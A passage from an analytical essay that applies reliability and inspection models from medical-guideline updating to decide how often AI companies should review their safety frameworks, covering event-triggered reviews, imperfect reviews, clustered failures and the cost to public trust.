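Medicine's rule of reviewing guidelines before one in ten is out of date doesn't require estimating costs. The share of AI frameworks still in their first version fell below 90% at 263 days, so the same rule gives a review interval of roughly eight to nine months.

That agrees fairly well with the inspection model. With the same AI lifetime, 263 days is the best interval if a review costs as much as having an outdated framework for about five and a half weeks. But the agreement depends on very little evidence, because 263 days is how long Google DeepMind happened to wait before revising its framework.

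The one-in-ten rule also depends heavily on how quickly documents go out of date when they are new. If AI frameworks went out of date at a constant rate with a median of 484 days, one in ten would be out of date after 74 days. The real curve was much flatter at first, apart from xAI's ten-day redraft. A company that used only the median and assumed a constant rate would therefore get a much shorter interval than one that used the whole curve.

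### Triggers and imperfect reviews

A company that also reviews its document after set events can schedule reviews less often. If the event-triggered reviews catch half of all failures as soon as they happen, scheduled reviews have to find only the other half, which has the same effect as halving *λ*. In the example where a review costs as much as a month of an outdated framework, the best interval rises from 7.5 months to about 10. If the event-triggered reviews catch three quarters of failures, it rises to about 14 months.

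This is a reason to be careful about long intervals. A company that overestimates how well its triggers work will schedule reviews too far apart, and the failures that triggers miss may be the most harmful, such as a risk that nobody thought to include. False alarms are less of a problem for the schedule because, although they add work, each one is also an extra chance to find a mistake.

Reviews can also miss outdated provisions, which then remain until at least the following review. If each review has a chance *p* of finding an outdated provision, the average delay grows from *T*/2 to *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). Under the simple formula, the best interval for the AI example falls from 6.8 months to 5.5 if reviews find 80% of outdated provisions, and to 3.9 if they find 50%.

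It might therefore be better to do many quick checks than a few thorough ones. In the Spanish tests of shorter literature searches, a search of the PLUS database took a tenth as long to design and run as the full search and found 10 of the 25 outdated recommendations. If designing and running the searches were the only work involved, running the quick search about six times as often as the full one would take 37% less time in total.

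In practice it probably would not work, because the formula for imperfect reviews holds only if each review has an independent chance of finding a failure that earlier ones missed. A second search of PLUS would still miss journals the database leaves out. Similarly, an AI company that asks the same staff to reread the same text every month will probably keep overlooking the same gaps. It would do better to vary who does the checking and how.

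A delay in fixing mistakes, like the 29 days that McFarlane and colleagues measured at NICE, does not change the best interval much, but it adds to the time that readers spend with the wrong advice. Fixing mistakes a month sooner does as much good as shortening the review interval by two months, because the shorter interval reduces the average delay by only one month.

### What the inspection model leaves out

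In the model, failures arrive at random and one at a time, but real failures often come together, as when a new AI model passes several tests at once. When they do, the date of a review can matter more than the interval between reviews. If a company releases a model every four months and its framework can go out of date only at a release, a review a week after each release would catch every failure within a week. A review a week before each release would take the same work but leave every failure in place for nearly four months.

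The rate at which documents go out of date may also change as they age. The American guidelines in Shekelle's study went out of date at a rate of about 0.03 a year at first and about 0.27 a year later. If doing a review were as bad as leaving an outdated guideline in use for a month, the best interval would be about 29 months for the young guidelines and 10 months for the older ones. Confirming an old text does not necessarily return it to the lower rate, so later reviews should come closer together.

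The Australian COVID-19 taskforce saw the opposite pattern. It needed weekly updates while trials were appearing quickly, and much less frequent ones once the evidence had settled. White and colleagues said they could have foreseen that more evidence would appear, but not when or how much. An AI company will probably find it just as hard to forecast its own obsolescence rate, *λ*, so it should recalculate the interval from time to time. If faster AI progress doubled *λ*, the best interval would shrink by 29%. If more powerful models also doubled the harm of an outdated rule, the interval would be half its original length.

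Finally, the model leaves out the trust a company loses when it changes its promises. If staff change the text only when something is wrong, the number of revisions depends mostly on how fast provisions fail, so the loss of trust should hardly affect the best interval. But reviewers may feel they ought to change something. If every review led to a revision, and the damage to trust were equivalent to three times the cost of the staff time, each review would in effect cost four times as much and the best interval would double.

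Frequent updating can also increase trust. In the survey of Australia's stroke guidelines, 69% of users said they trusted the living version more than the old fixed one. Only about 1% of the people on the mailing list answered any of the questions, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented. Those users also wanted the latest advice for their patients, whereas people who read a safety framework to hold a company to its commitments could well trust it less if it changed often.
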